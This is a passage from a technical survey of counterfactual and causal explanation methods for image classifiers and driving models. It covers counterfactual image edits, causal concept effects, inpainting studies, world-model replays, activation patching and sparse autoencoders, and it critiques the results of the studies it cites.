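The difference between 13 people out of 20 and none is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without explanations, people predicted a yes-or-no decision little better than by guessing. But the control group saw no explanations, so the study doesn't establish that counterfactual images work better than attribution maps. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, attribution maps raised only mild doubts about a faulty network, but that experiment used a different task and measure.

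GIFT, a follow-up that Zablocki presented in January 2025, turns many counterfactual images into a written explanation. A vision-language model lists the differences between each scene and its edited version. A language model uses these lists to propose what the classifier depends on, and GIFT tests each proposal with further image edits. All participants given GIFT's explanations found the flaw. This result is less impressive than it seems, because the text can name traffic in the left lane outright, while people who see only images have to notice it themselves.

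### Two right answers to the same question

In the image of a person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked road, either removing the wheels or adding crosswalk stripes changes the label to "pedestrian". Both answers are right because the classifier withheld that label only when the wheels were visible and the stripes were missing. Under Halpern's definition, each condition is therefore a cause of the outcome.

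The two counterfactuals would nonetheless lead an engineer to different repairs. The training data may need more people with bicycles if removing the wheels changes the label, but the classifier has learned a spurious correlation if adding stripes changes it. A tool that returns only the nearest counterfactual will miss one of these problems, and its distance measure determines which. If the wheels cover 1,000 pixels and the stripes would cover 9,000, removing the wheels is the smaller change when counting pixels, but the two changes are equal when counting objects.

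The counterfactual also depends on the tool's design. STEEX couldn't remove the bicycle, because it keeps the layout, but it might paint stripes if its regions include them as part of the road's appearance. SAFE would probably remove the bicycle instead of adding stripes. If we take the score for "not pedestrian" to be the negative of the pedestrian score, a Grad-CAM map for that label highlights only the wheels, so SAFE's penalty would discourage it from adding stripes. Two engineers using different tools could therefore each get a correct answer and believe it was the only one.

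Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals in many situations, which would solve the problem here. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual, which support claims of different strength. The table gives the smallest counterfactuals of each type for the person with the bicycle, whose label is "not pedestrian".

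| Type | Claim | Smallest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | no image without it gets this label | none exists |
| Sceptical necessary reason | changing it in this image changes the label, whatever replaces it | visible wheels; absent stripes |
| Global sufficient reason | no image with it gets this label | person without wheels; person with stripes; stripes without wheels |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | the same, using only features that this image lacks | stripes without wheels |
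| Credulous sufficient reason | putting it into this image changes the label | stripes; no wheels |

According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods produce the type in the last row, which makes the weakest claim. A counterfactual image with added stripes shows only that the stripes change the label in one scene. If we add stripes to an image of a bicycle alone, the score rises only from −2 to 0, and the label stays the same. By contrast, every image with stripes and no wheels gets the label "pedestrian", including an image of an empty crossing. This rule is more alarming, but a search for the smallest change to one image would miss it because it involves two changes, and one is enough to change the label.

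Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give the stronger kind of answer, which uses only features that the input lacks and guarantees that every input with those features gets a different label. Their framework assumes a finite list of features, each with a finite number of values, so someone has to decide what the features are before applying it to a street scene.

### Whether the change is the smallest, and whether it should be

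As with sufficient pixel sets, checking that an edit changes the decision is easy, but proving that no smaller edit would do so is much harder. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews research on this problem. For ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete, so this problem too has no fast general solution unless P = NP.

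Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for Wachter's minimisation problem can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, even for networks with a single hidden layer. They prove this by showing that such an algorithm could also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true.

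These results cover the hardest possible networks and assume yes-or-no inputs, whereas pixel values are closer to continuous. The problem is easy for some simple classifiers, such as the three-patch classifier, which compares a single weighted sum with a threshold. Artelt and colleagues recommend looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. STEEX, OCTET, SAFE and ACE in effect already do this, so for them "the smallest change" means the smallest change that the search found.

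People don't seem to look for the smallest change. Delaney and colleagues asked people to edit handwritten digits and simple drawings that a network had misclassified. The participants made larger, more meaningful changes than the algorithms did, and their edited images looked more like typical members of the target class. But someone who repairs a badly drawn 7 shows what they think a 7 looks like. An explanation of a network has to show what the network responds to, even if that is a faint mark no person would think to change.

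### When an edit changes several things

In another of SAFE's scenes, the decision changed from "stop" to "go" after the edit faded a pedestrian, faded a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. This shows that the three changes together are enough to alter the decision, but not that the decision model has learned to focus on relevant features, as Samadi and colleagues infer. The green light alone might have changed the decision, in which case the model would have chosen "go" with the pedestrian still in the road.

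The three changes have eight possible combinations, and the model has already classified two, so six more runs would show which changes are needed to alter the decision. This requires first separating the changes into three edits. Without this check, a counterfactual image can fail Halpern's third condition, which excludes superfluous parts from a cause.

Some unwanted changes come from the image generator. In Jeanneret and colleagues' portraits, the diffusion model sometimes altered a person's hair when the target was a smile, which is why ACE restores the areas that changed little. In a street scene, a generator that has learned to associate crossings with people might add a person as well as stripes, even if the stripes alone would change the classifier's decision. An engineer might then conclude that the classifier responds to people and miss its spurious reliance on stripes.

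The generator can also prevent the search from finding a change. If its training images never included a person pushing a bicycle at night, it may not be able to draw one. A simple precaution is to pass the unedited image through the generator and run the classifier on the result. If the label has already changed, the reconstruction caused the change.

Newer methods try to limit these side effects. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds causal guidance to the adversarial approach. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes and uses the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which restricts each edit to one feature. When SCE makes several edits of the same image, it blocks the kinds of change it has already used, so after an edit that removes the wheels, the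 next would change something else, perhaps the stripes.

A realistic edit may not be meaningful, because adversarial examples can exist even among realistic images. SCE therefore also searches with a smoother copy of the classifier.

### Edits that exploit a watermark

Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiling people in portraits with a watermark in the corner. The watermark was usually bolder in the pictures of smiling people, so the network learned to use it. One counterfactual image changed the person's mouth into a smile. Another kept the mouth the same and made the watermark bolder, which also changed the network's label to "smiling".

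Delzer and Bender call the second image a *false* counterfactual because the person isn't smiling. Although the image is wrong about the person's face, it accurately explains the network, as does an attribution map that highlights the brake light for a network that relies on it.

False counterfactuals can also help repair the network. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher judges whether each edited image's true class has changed. The teacher can be a person or, in experiments, a network without the fault. If the class hasn't changed, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. For the three-patch classifier, an edit might add stripes to an empty road, which raises the score from 0 to 2 and changes the classifier's output to "pedestrian". The teacher sees an empty crossing and labels it "not pedestrian". With enough such images in the training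 data, stripes predict a pedestrian less reliably, so the network has to learn a better sign.

Delzer and Bender compared correction methods on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. CFKD was the most consistently effective, although Bender also helped to develop it. Unlike the other methods, it doesn't need anyone to label in advance which images contain the misleading feature. It can work when every training image of one class has that feature and no image of the other class does, because the edits supply the missing combinations of class and feature.

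A car's classifier would be harder to repair this way. Each edit changes one class into another, so a complete check of a classifier with ten classes would have to cover 90 kinds of change, and a teacher would have to judge many images for each. CFKD can also correct only the faults that the edits reveal. If the generator can't draw a crossing without a person on it, the teacher will never see the empty crossings that the classifier gets wrong.

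## Measuring the effect of objects and concepts in a scene

A counterfactual image can show that crossing stripes change the label in one scene, but it can't show how often they would change it across all the scenes a car may encounter. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to measure this for concepts, meaning features of a scene that a person can name, such as stripes, a bicycle or darkness.

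### The causal concept effect

The causal concept effect is the classifier's average output with the concept set to present, minus its average output with the concept set to absent:

effect of C = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the output for image I, and E is the average over a set of scenes. For stripes in the three-patch example, there are four combinations of the other two patches.

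| Person | Wheels | Label without stripes | Label with stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | not pedestrian | pedestrian |
| no | yes | not pedestrian | not pedestrian |
| yes | no | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| yes | yes | not pedestrian | pedestrian |

Stripes change the label in two of the four combinations. If all four are equally common and "pedestrian" counts as 1, the effect is 0.5. If 90% of the scenes show a person without wheels and the other 10% are empty, the effect is 0.1. The effect therefore depends on the set of scenes as well as the classifier, so an engineer who measures it in a city can't assume it holds on country roads.

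It is much easier to sort existing images into those with and without stripes and compare the average outputs. But the result differs from the effect of the stripes whenever stripes tend to occur with something else that affects the output. In the earlier collection of scenes without wheels, where people were more common on crossings, the comparison gave a difference of 80 percentage points, although the effect of the stripes was only 50.

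A concept can appear to matter even when the classifier ignores it. Goyal and colleagues imagine training images in which cars and bicycles usually occur together. If editing out the cars leaves the output for "bicycle" almost unchanged, cars have almost no effect on it, but images with cars will still get the label "bicycle" more often.

The experiments tested how well a generative model could estimate the effect, using images made under controlled conditions so that the true effect was known. In one dataset, a network distinguished horizontal from vertical bars, and the concept was the bar's colour. In another, it distinguished bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the picture. The generative model either generated pairs of images that differed only in the concept, or changed the concept in a given image.

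| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | New pairs | Edits of given images | Comparison of existing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

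In the first row, the network ignores colour, but comparing existing images gives 0.21. This is close to the difference between 60% and 40%, so it reflects how the researchers built the dataset. The new pairs give nearly the right answer in every row. The edits of given images miss about half of the larger effects and almost all of the effect in the third row. This is a concern for accident investigators, who must explain a given image and can't replace it with a new one.

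### Simulating, painting out and generating

Setting stripes to "present" requires an image of the scene with stripes. A simulator can add or delete an object in the scene description and render the scene again. CARLA, the driving simulator used in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, can remove one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The object's shadow and reflections normally disappear too, because the renderer computes them from the objects present. But a classifier may respond differently to rendered stripes than to worn paint on a wet road, and the simulator can't show how large that difference is.

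Inpainting removes an object from a photograph and fills the gap with plausible background, but keeps the rest of the real camera image. The fill may contain errors, and according to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainting models often put unwanted new objects in the gap. Some newer tools, trained on pairs of images with and without an object, can also remove the object's visual effects within the region they repaint, but a long shadow may extend beyond that region. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares three removal tools on driving images. People viewed the original and edited frames side by side and rated whether the object was gone, whether its visual effects were gone, and whether the rest of the frame was intact.

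Removing a car from an image but leaving its shadow can reverse the result of the test. Suppose a classifier outputs "vehicle" if it finds either a car's body or its shadow. If only the body is removed, the classifier still outputs "vehicle", so the car seems to have no effect, even though removing both the body and the shadow would change the output.

Concepts such as night or rain have no outline to paint over, so one has to generate the whole scene again. The generator can then change anything in the picture and may add things that usually accompany the concept. Goyal and colleagues recommend two checks. Changing the object's class should have a large effect on the label, and changing a dummy concept assigned by coin toss should have almost none. A generator that fails either check probably gives wrong estimates, but one that passes both may still give wrong estimates for other concepts,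 such as stripes.

An object's measured effect also depends on the starting scene. Lusvarghi and colleagues, who study planned movement, add objects to an empty road instead of removing them from a full one. In their example of two cars that each keep a vehicle waiting, this shows that either car would have been enough. Removing just one car would miss this, because the other would still keep the vehicle waiting. But if two parked cars block the road only together, adding either one alone will make it seem not to matter.

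### Removing the surroundings of an object

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used inpainting to test how much the recognition of an object depends on the other objects in a photograph. The network they studied scores an image for each of 80 classes, such as "keyboard". For each object, they made one image without it and several images that kept it but lacked one other object. A network that recognises keyboards by their appearance should give every image with the keyboard a higher keyboard score than the image without it.

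In 34% of cases, at least one image that still contained the object scored lower than the image without it. In one photograph, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with the keyboard painted out and 1.99 with the keyboard visible but the monitors painted out. The network failed this test for computer mice in more than 90% of cases, although it recognised them very accurately in ordinary photographs. The test is strict, because a photograph with many companion objects gives the network many chances to fail. When Shetty and colleagues instead compared the score of the image without the object to the average score of the other images, the failure rate was 24%.

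A second experiment, closer to driving, used a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Painting out a car noticeably changed how accurately the network outlined the road in 21% of images and the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the network labelled road as sidewalk. Shetty and colleagues argue that editing artefacts can't explain this, since most removals had little effect on most classes, and artefacts would have affected them all. Their argument rules out a general problem with the inpainting, but not one specific to cars. A car usually stands on the road, so the inpainting tool has to generate road surface where the network must distinguish road from sidewalk.

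Unedited photographs provide some independent support. The network's outline of the road overlapped with the correct one by 86% in photographs with cars and 68% in those without. For sidewalks, the figures were 67% and 40%. The researchers then trained a network on both the original images and copies with objects painted out. Removing cars affected this network's outline of the road in only 9% of images and its outline of the sidewalk in 14%. In photographs without cars, the overlap rose to 72% for roads and 46% for sidewalks. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that photographs without cars are also harder for other reasons.

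Without such edits, a difference between groups of photographs is hard to interpret. Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, trained a detector to recognise six kinds of emergency and service vehicle, such as fire engines and tow trucks. They tested it on four sets of 43 photographs.

| Test photographs | Vehicles detected correctly |
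|---|---|
| Random selection | 34 of 54 (63%) |
| With people | 25 of 45 (56%) |
| With buildings | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| With people and buildings | 38 of 58 (66%) |

Vonder Haar and colleagues conclude that buildings contributed a great deal to the correct detections. But the four sets contain different photographs, not the same ones with buildings added or removed. Vehicles photographed in front of buildings may be closer to the camera or less crowded together. The last row also fits poorly with their conclusion, because the detector did little better on that set than on the random selection, even though every photograph in it has a building. A much better test would be to paint the buildings out of the same photographs and run the detector again.

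### Testing written hypotheses

Measuring a concept's effect requires choosing the concept first. The tool GIFT automates that choice by turning counterfactual images into written hypotheses about a classifier. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool tests these hypotheses.

GIFT first filters the concepts using a step that takes little compute. A model that answers questions about images checks which images contain each concept, and GIFT ranks the concepts by how strongly they are associated with the classifier's output. For the highest-ranked concepts, an image-editing model adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The causal concept effect is the size of the average change in the output.

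In one demonstration, the classifier had learned to recognise images with a red metal object. The hypothesis "a red metal object" had a measured effect of 62%, and none of the less exact hypotheses, such as "a red object", exceeded 43%. Removing all the red objects changed the output, but adding a red object that wasn't metal did not. The correct hypothesis ranked highest, but 62% is hard to interpret, because the correct rule should have an effect of 100% with perfect edits and a perfect classifier. For a classifier trained to recognise any metal object, GIFT found the right rule but measured an effect of only 24%. Failed edits probably account for much of the shortfall, so a concept with a low measured effect may still be important.

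The filter can also discard a real cause, because it relies on association. Suppose stripes and bicycles always occur together, and a person appears in half the scenes with them and half the scenes without them. The three-patch classifier then labels exactly the scenes with a person "pedestrian". Stripes are not associated with the label, so the filter ranks them last. Yet adding or removing stripes, with everything else unchanged, would change the label in half the scenes.

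Averaging can also hide an effect. If a concept switches the label on in half the scenes and off in the other half, its average effect is 0. Zablocki and colleagues write that a value close to zero means the concept has no causal effect in isolation, but in this case it has an effect in every scene. Reporting the two kinds of change separately would avoid the problem.

GIFT found that traffic in the left lane of a street scene could wrongly rule out a right turn. This flaw concerns a driving decision, but the same procedure would work for an object classifier, such as one for pedestrians, if the editing model can add and remove crossing stripes convincingly.

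### Concepts that affect other concepts

The causal concept effect measures how a classifier's output changes when one concept changes and the others are held fixed. In a street scene, however, rain also leads to wet roads, open umbrellas and lit headlights. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) includes these effects by combining a causal model of the concepts, a generator that turns concepts into an image, and the classifier. After an intervention on one concept, the causal model updates the concepts that depend on it, and the generator produces the resulting image for the classifier.

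The framework reports the *probability of sufficiency*, which is the probability that adding the concept would have produced the label in cases that have neither. In the three-patch example, three of the four combinations without stripes are not labelled "pedestrian", and adding stripes changes the label in two of them. If the combinations are equally common, the probability of sufficiency is 2/3, compared with a causal concept effect of 1/2. The probability of sufficiency is higher because it leaves out the combination with a person and no wheels, which is already labelled "pedestrian".

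Bjøru and colleagues tested the framework on portraits, with classifiers for age and attractiveness. Adding grey hair changed the label for 32% of the people a classifier had labelled "young", and adding glasses changed it for 0.2%. Grey hair changed the label much more often for men (58%) than for women (18%).

In one test, it made a moderate difference whether a change to one feature could affect others. For young women without make-up whom a classifier labelled "not attractive", adding make-up changed the label with a probability of 0.41 when it could also affect other features, such as the apparent shape of the nose, and 0.35 when those features were held fixed. The difference could be much larger in a street scene, as with the classifier that detects a car by either its body or its shadow.

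The framework needs a correct causal model of the concepts, and the researchers acknowledge how uncertain theirs was. They used a language model to help decide the direction of the causal arrows, and one arrow, from gender to smiling, might only reflect how the photographs were selected. Even a correct set of arrows doesn't determine the counterfactual probabilities exactly. For make-up, all models consistent with the arrows and the data give values between 0.40 and 0.44. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but it assumes the arrows are correct. Another weakness is that the generator drew grey hair rather badly, which may have contributed to the changes in the label.

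The researchers also compared their results with TCAV, which finds a direction inside the network that corresponds to a concept. TCAV ranked arched eyebrows as the most helpful feature for being labelled "attractive", with a score of 0.995 for women, but giving women arched eyebrows changed the label with a probability of only 0.034. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts distorted TCAV's scores. That may be right, but the two measures also differ. TCAV's score is the share of images in which a tiny step towards the concept raises the class score at all, so a concept that raises it slightly in every image gets a score of 1, even if it never changes a label.

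### Removing 3,000 objects from street scenes

The broadest test on real street images concerns planned movement and not object labels. Panda and colleagues took 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. They used one network to find the objects and another to outline them, then painted out each object in turn with a generative model, about 3,000 in all. They ran the driving model Alpamayo 1 on the original and edited images. The model produces several possible paths each time, so they averaged these and measured

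AD = average over the points t of the distance between the mean path for the edited image and the mean path for the original

The table gives the results for six kinds of object. "Ranked first" means that the object had the largest AD in its scene.

| Object | Number removed | Mean AD | Share ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m | 7.7% |
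| Person | 604 | 0.458 m | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 m | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m | 5.0% |

Removing traffic lights shifts the path more than removing cars does, although the lights occupy far fewer pixels. Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. Both differences seem reasonable for a driving model. However, the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Some scenes also have several red lights facing the car, so the car must still stop when one is removed. Because of this overdetermination, 0.758 metres may understate how much the model relies on red lights.

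Other results are less reassuring. Each scene contains about 15 objects, so an object picked at random would rank first about 7% of the time. People and traffic lights rank first only slightly more often than that. Fire hydrants, of which there were 17, had a higher mean AD than people, and in one scene the most influential object was one the detector had labelled a tennis racket.

Only 5.7% of objects kept exactly the same rank across three random seeds, so the rankings depend strongly on the seed, which determines the paths the model samples. Of the top three objects, 39.7% stayed in the top three. These figures are well above chance, since random rankings of 15 objects would give an object the same rank all three times in less than 1% of cases. But they are too low to support a statement such as "the car slowed because of this pedestrian" from a single run. It would help to run the unedited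 image repeatedly and measure how much the path shifts when no objects are removed.

In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the scene as a whole. One would also expect a share this close to half if many removals shifted the path in a random direction.

The researchers also blanked out all the other cameras and gave the model a single still image, to isolate the effect of each removal. The inpainting makes the front view look realistic, but the complete input is still unlike the input from a normal drive.

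### Following a removal through the network

Panda and colleagues also compared the model's internal numbers at each layer for each original image and its edited version. They calculated 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 0 if the lists are proportional. The model, Alpamayo 1, has a vision encoder, a language model with 36 layers, and a trajectory module that produces the path.

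In the language model, the difference barely changed until layer 15. It then grew to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks at the positions of the removed objects, but remained close to 0 for cars and bicycles. At the handoff to the trajectory module, the median difference was only 0.0002. The researchers sorted the removals by whether this difference and the change in the best path's accuracy were each above or below their medians.

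| | Larger change in accuracy | Smaller change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger difference at the handoff | 33.0% ("coupled") | 16.9% ("decoupled") |
| Smaller difference at the handoff | 16.9% ("silent") | 33.1% ("transparent") |

Splitting both measures at their medians makes diagonally opposite cells about equal for any model. If the two measures were unrelated, every cell would contain 25%. The table shows a moderate relationship. About two thirds of the cases with an above-median difference at the handoff also have an above-median change in accuracy, compared with half by chance.

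Some of the "silent" removals shifted the path by more than a metre with almost no difference at the handoff. Panda and colleagues describe the trajectory module as an amplifier that typically enlarges tiny differences by a factor of about 50 to 100. They also suggest that some information bypasses the handoff position they measured. If so, the amplification may be smaller than it looks, because the trajectory module would have received a larger difference by another route. Comparing two runs can't separate these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements show what changes inside the model, but not which of those changes cause the new path.

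### Replaying a drive with a different action

After a crash, people often want to know what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. Driving world models seem suited to answering this question. These generative networks take a video of the road and a planned path and produce a video of what the camera would record along that path. Several developers describe them as capable of counterfactual prediction.

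*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual method does not produce a counterfactual prediction. It gives the model the alternative path and the video up to the moment of the decision, but not the recording of what happened next. If a car then came out of a side street, the model's input does not show it, and the model may produce a plausible video of an empty junction. Of the three steps for computing a counterfactual, the method omits abduction, which uses what happened to infer the conditions of the actual case.

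Real roads can't provide the right answer to compare with, because each drive happens only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore built 186 cases in CARLA and ran each one three times. One run recorded the original drive, including an event such as a car emerging from a side street. Another repeated it with the camera car accelerating, braking or stopping, which gave the true counterfactual video P. The third used the same new movement but left out the event, which gave the video U. They scored each prediction Y by

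recovered fraction = [Δ(Y) − Δ(U)] / [Δ(P) − Δ(U)], where Δ(Y) = similarity of Y to P − similarity of Y to U

The recovered fraction is 1 for a video identical to P and 0 for one identical to U. Suppose P and U have a similarity of 0.90, so Δ(P) is 0.10 and Δ(U) is −0.10. A prediction with a similarity of 0.93 to P and 0.95 to U has a Δ of −0.02 and a recovered fraction of 0.4, so it is closer to U, the video without the event.

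The researchers tested two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, and used two image networks to measure similarity. They also tried adding the missing evidence by estimating the distance of every pixel in the recording, working out where those pixels would appear from the car's new position, and using the world model to fill the gaps.

| World model | Usual method | With the recording added |
|---|---|---|
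| Vista | 0.38 and 0.33 | 0.70 and 0.65 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 and 0.24 | 0.67 and 0.64 |

The usual predictions were closer to a world in which the event never happened. A classifier run on such a video would label a different episode, possibly one without the vehicle that mattered. Adding the recording roughly doubled the scores, but little of that gain came from the world models. For Vista, moving the recorded pixels to the new viewpoint and filling the gaps with its usual prediction already gave 0.68 and 0.65. Having Vista then complete the scene mainly made the video look better.

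A control experiment showed that the recovered fraction is good at detecting whether a car emerges from the side street, but not whether it is the same car in the same street. When the researchers used the evidence from a different case with a similar event, the recovered fraction for Vista, by one of the two similarity measures, was 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the right case. A separate measure of visual difference did distinguish the two cases, at 0.564 for the wrong one and 0.225 for the right one.

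The predictions cover one second, and the other road users follow fixed scripts. Real people could hardly react to a change in the car's behavior in that time, but they could over several seconds. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down but keeps walking in the predicted video. To reconstruct the 5.6 seconds of the Tempe crash, an investigator would also need a model of how the woman might have responded to a braking car.

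## Interventions on internal features and on stated reasons

Painting a pedestrian out of an image changes many of a network's internal activations. Comparing the network's runs on the original and edited images layer by layer, as Panda and colleagues did, shows where the activations differ but not which differences alter the output. *Activation patching* can test which differences matter by running the network on both images, copying one or more activations from one run into the other, and letting the network compute everything after them as usual. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe this as fixing a variable at the value it would take for a different input.

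### Copying an activation between two images

A common way to report the result is as the share of the effect restored:

share restored = (patched score − score without the pedestrian) / (score with the pedestrian − score without the pedestrian)

Suppose the three-patch classifier recognises a person through two internal units, one for legs, which adds 2 points, and one for a head, which adds 1. An image of a person on an unmarked road without a bicycle scores 3, and the same image with the person painted out scores 0. Copying the legs unit's value from the run on the first image into the run on the second raises the score from 0 to 2, which restores 2/3 of the effect and reaches the threshold for "pedestrian". Copying only the head unit's value restores 1/3 and leaves the score at 1, below the threshold.

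An engineer can also copy in the other direction, from the empty-road run into the run with the person. Here the two directions agree because the points add up. But if the next layer instead gave 3 points whenever at least one unit was active, copying just one unit into the empty-road run would restore the whole effect, while copying just one unit from the empty-road run into the run with the person would change nothing. Either unit would be sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so an engineer who patched in only one direction could conclude that the legs unit accounts for all of the effect or none of it, depending on the direction.

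The network produces every copied value for some image, which isn't guaranteed when one sets an activation to zero. The combination of values may still be unnatural, such as legs without a head. The result also depends on the second image. If the painting-out tool leaves the pedestrian's shadow behind, any unit that responds only to the shadow has the same value in both runs, and patching will miss its influence.

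### A causal graph of filters

Patching one unit gives no overview of a network with thousands of filters, the small pattern detectors in convolutional layers. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, 2024) produces an overview by cutting connections instead of copying activations. For a given class, the method first cuts the connection from each unit in the last hidden layer to the class score and measures the change over many images of that class. A unit counts as critical if a statistical test at the 5% level finds that cutting its connection lowers the score, and as harmful if cutting it raises the score. The method then moves back one layer at a time towards the input, cutting only the connections that lead to critical units. This produces a graph of the filters that matter for that class.

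To check the graphs, the researchers masked critical units in four networks trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on a class fell drastically before they had masked 20% of its critical units. Masking half of them removed no more than 3.8% of a network's units on average. Comparing this with masking the same number of random units would make the evidence stronger. The graphs were also stable. When the researchers weakened the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, 98% to 100% of the units appeared every time.

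A statistically significant effect can be tiny if there are enough images. In a layer of 512 filters with no average effect, about 26 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Testing units one at a time also misses units whose role another unit can take over.

Ahmad and colleagues also turned their graphs into attribution maps. These changed less than other methods' maps when the researchers added noise to the image, but on ImageNet they were only about as good as the others at identifying the regions that the output depended on. The graphs are therefore mainly useful for understanding the network's interior. One of the researchers worked at the carmaker Audi, but the experiments used digits and everyday photographs, not road scenes. The graphs are meant for experts, and they don't show what a filter represents.

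### Neurons that respond to an absence

People usually work out what a neuron represents by looking at the images that activate it most. This fails for a neuron that responds when something is missing. *What is Missing?* uses an intervention to define such neurons. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. This requires a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, and a positive input that keeps the neuron active when the concept is absent. In the three-patch example, the pedestrian score meets this definition for wheels, which have a weight of −2. The person and the stripes supply the positive input.

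An attribution map can't highlight a concept that is absent from the image, so the researchers compute the map for the same output on images of other classes, where the concept appears and gets a negative value. They also search for the image patches that lower a neuron's activation most.

Researchers tested three ImageNet networks. For each channel in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image. The table gives the average activation.

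| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, though they cover under 5% of a 224 × 224 image. Random patches had little effect, so pasting in a patch can't alone explain the drop. The effect is less clear in the transformer, ViT-B/16, where even the most activating patches lowered the activation slightly. Many of the neurons seem to help separate similar classes. For example, one that responds to border collies is suppressed by features of another breed, the Leonberger.

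If wheels suppress a detector's "pedestrian" label, engineers who examine maps only for detected pedestrians without bicycles will not see the problem. They will learn of it only when the detector misses a person pushing a bicycle. Computing the pedestrian map on images of bicycles would reveal it beforehand. Similarly, computing the map for a "not pedestrian" output on images of crossings can show that the output rises when stripes are absent. *What is Missing?* does not test detectors or street scenes, so this use of its method is untried.

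The paper's experiment on skin lesions shows that a repaired network can still rely on the absence of a feature. In the training images, every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A common repair penalises the network during training if the map for "benign" highlights the patch. The repaired network classified 77% of lesions correctly when there were no patches, up from 51%. But when the researchers put patches beside malignant lesions, it recognised only 17% of them, because it still relied on the absence of a patch to identify malignancy. Penalising the patch in the map for "malignant" as well raised these figures to 81% and 43%.

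The researchers' conclusion that the second repair removed the bias is too strong, because adding a patch still lowered the repaired network's accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%. They point out that a network trained without patches also scored 81%, but that figure comes from images without patches.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them by rewriting a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given image. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a ConvNeXt-Tiny network that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature layer divides the image into 7 × 7 cells, with a list x of 768 numbers for each. The autoencoder turns x into 8,192 features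 z, and then z back into an approximation x̂ of the original list:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises the squared error between x̂ and x, plus 0.01 times the average size of the features. The second term pushes most features to zero.

Sharma picked eight features that seemed to correspond to visible parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 image cells that activated each one most. He compared two interventions. One set the feature to zero and let the network finish its calculation. The other blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was most active, together with the surrounding cells.

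| Intervention | Average drop in the correct class's score | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero in its strongest cell | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature set to zero in all 49 cells | 0.098 | 0% |
| Region around the strongest cell blurred | 4.503 | 22% |
| Random region of the same kind blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Turning the activations into features and back introduces errors, so Sharma measured the first two drops relative to a run with the autoencoder but no feature removed. Zeroing a random feature had almost no effect, so the eight features contributed something. The largest drop, 0.237, came from a feature for the wing and engine area of the Boeing 747.

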